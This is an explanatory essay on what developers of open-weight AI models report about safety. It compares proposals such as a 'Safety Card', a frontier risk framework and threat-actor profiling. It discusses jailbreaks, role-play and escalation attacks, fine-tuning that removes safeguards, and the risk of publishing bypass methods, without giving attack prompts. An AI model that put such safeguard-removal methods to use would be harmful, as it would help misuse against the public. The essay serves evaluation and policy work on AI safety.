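Most developers of open-weight models omit from their reports the information that outsiders can't recover from the weights. Several groups have proposed what developers should report, and the proposals overlap less than one might expect.

### What do developers report now?

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the American research institute RAND, that current evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches for open models. They also checked whether 37 families of open-weight models, released from 2025 through April 2026, followed these approaches. Only one family fulfilled all of the approaches labeled PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none.

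Few developers test what happens when someone fine-tunes their model for harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which cites Paskov and colleagues among its sources, describes such tests as necessary for a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model but "currently uncommon in practice." Such tests were therefore still unusual a year after OpenAI ran them on gpt-oss.

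An earlier study, *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software), covers the huge number of less famous models. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues collected data on about 700,000 Hugging Face projects in June 2024 and identified 456,545 as ready to use. Of these, 15.9% had documentation of how the developer had evaluated the model, and only 2.2%, or about 10,000, had documentation of its risks.

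The 2.2% figure makes the situation look worse than it was for the average user. The 2024 preprint *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* counted a project as ready to use if it met any one of three conditions, such as working with Hugging Face's own tools. That includes many hobby projects and small adaptations that hardly anyone downloads. The preprint also excluded gated models, which people must request access to, and some of those may have had better documentation.

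Their other findings are harder to explain away. Among about 7,900 projects with enough information to compare, developers who reported evaluations were much more likely to document risks too. But among 789 models on Hugging Face's main public leaderboard, higher-scoring models were less likely to have risk documentation. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that developers competing for rank put less effort into looking for their models' weaknesses.

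In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyzed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, and 75.2% of the cards had what the researchers call safety-specific fields.

That 75.2% is probably too generous, because the researchers identified safety information by keyword search. Their list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes any word beginning with "capabilit," so a card mentioning a model's "coding capabilities" would count. In the safety sections, they found many general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content," with no account of what the developer had tested.

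Chae and colleagues also found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much information about safety and governance its card included. This suggests that companies relying on popular models either haven't pressed the developers for better documentation or have done so without success.

### What do the proposals ask for?

Chae and colleagues propose a standard "Safety Card" for open-weight models that puts the most emphasis on a model's history. The developer would name the base model and any other models that helped train the new one, for example by writing training examples or grading answers. Developers often train one model on another's output, and the new model can pick up the older one's habits, including failures to recognize what it should refuse. Someone who downloads the new model usually can't tell that this has happened.

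The card also has fields for the source of the feedback used in training (people or an AI model) and for what the developer did not test. It has separate lines for the model's response to direct harmful requests, reworded requests, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks. A single "refusal rate" could hide a weakness like DeepSeek V4 Pro's, which appeared only under attack.

But the card leaves out some of the most important information. It covers how much effort it takes to remove a model's safeguards, but not how dangerous the model is without them. It has no field for help with biological weapons, and its only question about hacking is whether the model resists requests for malicious code. Test scores are optional, and the card doesn't cover why the developer considered the release acceptable.

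Casper and colleagues offer no template for these reports, because their paper sets out 16 unsolved technical problems and treats documentation as outside its scope. Still, they conclude that the field needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. Their discussion of data filtering shows why. Filtering was ineffective when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss, although it has worked for other researchers. Removing a whole field of science seems to work better than removing a niche topic or a tendency such as toxicity. Unless developers report details such as how much computing power they used for filtering, others can't easily learn from the failures.

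The most demanding proposal comes from Concordia AI and Z.ai. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) would have developers test the most dangerous version that someone could make from the weights and compare it with models already available. Developers would repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the form of release. In the model card, they would state whether their safety monitoring covers the model's full reasoning or only its final answers, and what risk remains. Z.ai had reported much less than this for GLM-5.2 five months earlier.

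A safety report means little unless the developer says which attackers it is worried about. A model might be little help to a trained biologist with a laboratory but a great deal of help to a beginner. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) finds that developers often leave this assumption vague or unstated. Zhang proposes that they describe the attacker before testing begins, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly register their analysis plans before a trial so that they can't adjust them to fit the results.

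The table compares the proposals, with one item added from the EU code.

| What to report | Who raises it | Could outsiders supply it from the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| How the model responds to harmful requests and jailbreaks | Chae and colleagues | Yes |
| What it can do after harmful fine-tuning | Casper and colleagues; Tse and colleagues | Yes, with enough data, skill and hardware |
| How its dangerous abilities compare with other models' | Tse and colleagues | Yes |
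| Which other models it came from or learned from | Chae and colleagues | Partly; they can sometimes identify the base model |
| How much training data the developer filtered, and how | Casper and colleagues | No, though they can test what the model knows |
| Who or what supplied feedback in training | Chae and colleagues | No |
| What the developer's monitoring covers | Tse and colleagues | No |
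| What kind of attacker the tests assumed | Zhang | No |
| What the developer did not test | Chae and colleagues | No |
| Why the developer considered the release acceptable | The EU code | No |

Every developer should report the items that outsiders can't supply. Most of them take little work to report. A company that filtered its data knows roughly how much it removed, and writing that down takes far less work than building a test for biological weapons. The first three items take more work, and outsiders can often help with them, but only the developer can make sure the results exist before the release. The amount of that testing required should depend on how dangerous the model might be.

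A list of what the developer didn't test is one of the most useful things a report can contain, even if it may make the developer look careless. Outside groups can use it to decide what to try next. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, for example, OpenAI warned that it might not have drawn out everything gpt-oss could do, since earlier research had got better results from software that helps an agent track its progress and hand parts of a task to other agents.

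### What if a developer publishes more than the weights?

A developer can also release more of its work, so that readers have less to take on trust. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing center CSCS do this with their Apertus models. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two new versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The project publishes the training data, the code and a charter of the principles meant to guide the models' behavior.

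It also publishes versions from several stages of training. For the larger model, people can download the base model, the version after training on example answers, the version after reinforcement learning and the final one. An outsider could send the same harmful requests to all four and see at which stage the model learned to refuse them. Nobody outside Moonshot could do this with Kimi K2.5, which was released without a base model.

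Publishing the training data also helps people find out whether a model trained on test questions. They can search Apertus's training data, but for Mistral 3 they have to rely on weak statistical methods. The Apertus report has an appendix on how the team removed test questions from its fine-tuning data, so readers can check that work.

Even this much openness doesn't show what a particular data filter achieved. Outside groups could use the data and code to train an unfiltered model for comparison, but very few could afford it. The first generation of Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 27 times as many as each model in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment. If the developer has already made such a comparison, even on a small model, it should publish the result.

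Releasing everything doesn't replace safety testing. Before release, the Apertus team tested the models by hand in nine areas, including weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, child sexual abuse and harmful health advice. Xu and colleagues write that every claim in their report can be traced to something they have released. That is more plausible for the training than for manual tests. The results of manual tests depend on what the testers typed and how they judged the answers, so readers need a written account of the tests.

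Apertus also partly solves the problem that developers can't reach people who have downloaded a flawed model. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the final models, and the team can then send updates to those who deploy them. This should help a hospital or software company that wants to hear about problems, but it won't do much about attackers, who can get a copy from someone else. The models' Apache 2.0 license allows redistribution, and Chae and colleagues argue that it leaves little legal room to restrict use.

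Apertus is an unusual case, though. It is a public project, so it has less reason than a company to keep its methods secret, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models are still less capable than other open-weight models. A company with a stronger model would give away more by publishing its data and might create more risk. It could still release earlier versions, as Apertus did, unless an earlier version is more dangerous than the final one, as with the unfiltered Kimi K3.1 Pro.

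### How much should small developers have to do?

The Apertus report has more than 130 pages and names more than 100 contributors. A few volunteers who adapt a model in their spare time can't produce anything similar. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that thorough evaluations may be unaffordable for such teams. They also cite a Hugging Face survey in which people said the risk section was the longest and hardest part of a model card to complete.

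Heavy requirements could also reduce competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules that penalize open-weight systems would favor closed ones and leave leadership in open models to other countries. A reporting duty that applies equally to both, as California's does, doesn't penalize openness. But tests for harmful fine-tuning would add costs for developers that publish weights. That seems fair for powerful models, because those developers avoid the cost of monitoring users and responding to misuse while the model is in circulation. The added cost would be hard to justify for a small model with a low-risk use, such as translating recipes.

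Developers of less capable models could face lighter requirements. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for an open model that surpasses the best closed models. An open model that matches those closed models would go through standard evaluations, and one well below them would need only simplified evaluation and self-regulation.

Like Moonshot's defense of K3.1 Pro, this scale compares open models with closed ones, which an attacker may want to avoid anyway. Tse and colleagues partly recognize this problem, since they also say an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. But a developer that read only their three tiers could conclude that it had little to do.

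Comparing a model only with other open models has a different problem. Suppose each developer may skip the full tests if its model is no more than 5% better than the best open model on some measure of dangerous ability. After ten such releases in a row, the newest model could be

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times as capable as the first, or 63% better, without anyone having run the full tests. OpenAI gave a similar warning about gpt-oss, writing that a series of open releases could push abilities to dangerous levels without any single large jump.

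A fixed threshold would avoid both problems. Chae and colleagues suggest linking requirements to training compute, benchmark scores or the scale of deployment. Compute is easy to measure but becomes a weaker indicator of ability as training methods improve. Scale of deployment is a poor guide for open weights, because the developer doesn't know it in advance and an attacker needs only one copy. Scores on public tests of hacking and biology are probably the best of the three for deciding which developers must do more, provided that outsiders can rerun the tests to catch a developer that deliberately scores low.

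Below the threshold, a report could fit on a page. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model could name the original, say what data they added and report whether the model still refuses a standard set of harmful requests. The refusal test matters because, as Tse and colleagues point out, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. The person doing the fine-tuning may not notice.

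Chae and colleagues have a weaker reply to the complaint about the burden of reporting. They acknowledge research showing that mandatory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform consumers, but argue that readers of model cards are more expert. Even if that is true and the reports are useful to readers, developers still have to do the work of writing them. The Safety Card has more than a hundred checkboxes, and Chae and colleagues strongly recommend all but one of its sections for every open-weight model.

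### Could a full report help attackers?

Some details in a safety report could help people misuse the model. For example, the Safety Card has a field for the most effective way to bypass the safeguards, and that method would work indefinitely on every downloaded copy.

Some details are riskier to publish than others. Withholding a jailbreak offers limited protection, since anyone with the weights and some skill can remove the refusals, though it may still slow down people who lack those skills. Publishing a list of exactly which biology papers a developer removed from its training data is more worrying, because an attacker could use it to work out what to add back. An attacker could use the expert data with which OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous in the same way.

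Developers can report most of what readers need without such details. A developer can report how much biology data it removed, how it chose that data and how the model's scores changed, without listing the removed papers. It can also report that a simple jailbreak succeeded 98% of the time and leave out the prompt. Readers then know not to rely on the model's refusals, which is the main thing a company building on the model needs to know.

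Qualified testers can receive the rest privately. Z.ai took a step in this direction with its next model, GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues describe how selected security partners tested it under controlled conditions before Z.ai offered it more widely and through an API. Z.ai published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Such early access also solves the timing problem.

Private disclosure requires the public to trust people it can't see. Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's own statement about the GLM-5.3 tests but do not say what the partners found. A developer that withholds details from the public should at least publish who received them, what those recipients were allowed to examine and whether they agreed with its conclusions. It should also say what it left out and why, so that readers can judge whether it withheld details because they were dangerous or because they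 were embarrassing.

Government institutes are well suited to receive sensitive results because they already handle secret tests and have no product to sell. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the voluntary American review should stop excluding open-weight models. Including them would give American developers an established way to share sensitive results before publishing weights. Signatories of the EU code can already do this through the AI Office.

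### Could reports become a formality?

A developer can fill in every field of a template and tell readers almost nothing. Chae and colleagues discuss this risk as "safetywashing," in which a company appears safe by publishing information or meeting targets that do little to make its models safer. Parts of their own card make this easy. One checkbox is for models with no technical mechanism to enforce limits on use, which describes practically every open-weight model. A developer could tick another, "resists role-play jailbreaks," after trying two or three.

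Chae and colleagues' main defense is that selective disclosure would be harder because a developer would have to keep its Safety Card, usage policy and license consistent. This might expose a developer whose license allows something its policy forbids, but not one that tested the model badly, since all three documents could agree and still be wrong about the model. Outside audits and checks by hosting platforms, which they also suggest, would do more.

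Public weights let outsiders rerun the developer's tests. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face could do this for its most popular models and show the results next to the developer's. Developers would then have a reason to test carefully, at least on the items that outsiders can check.

For the other items, specific answers are harder to fake than general ones. A company that says "We filtered harmful content" hasn't committed to anything specific, but if it says "We removed 8% of documents, using a classifier that also removed many harmless ones", a former employee, an auditor or a later paper could contradict it.
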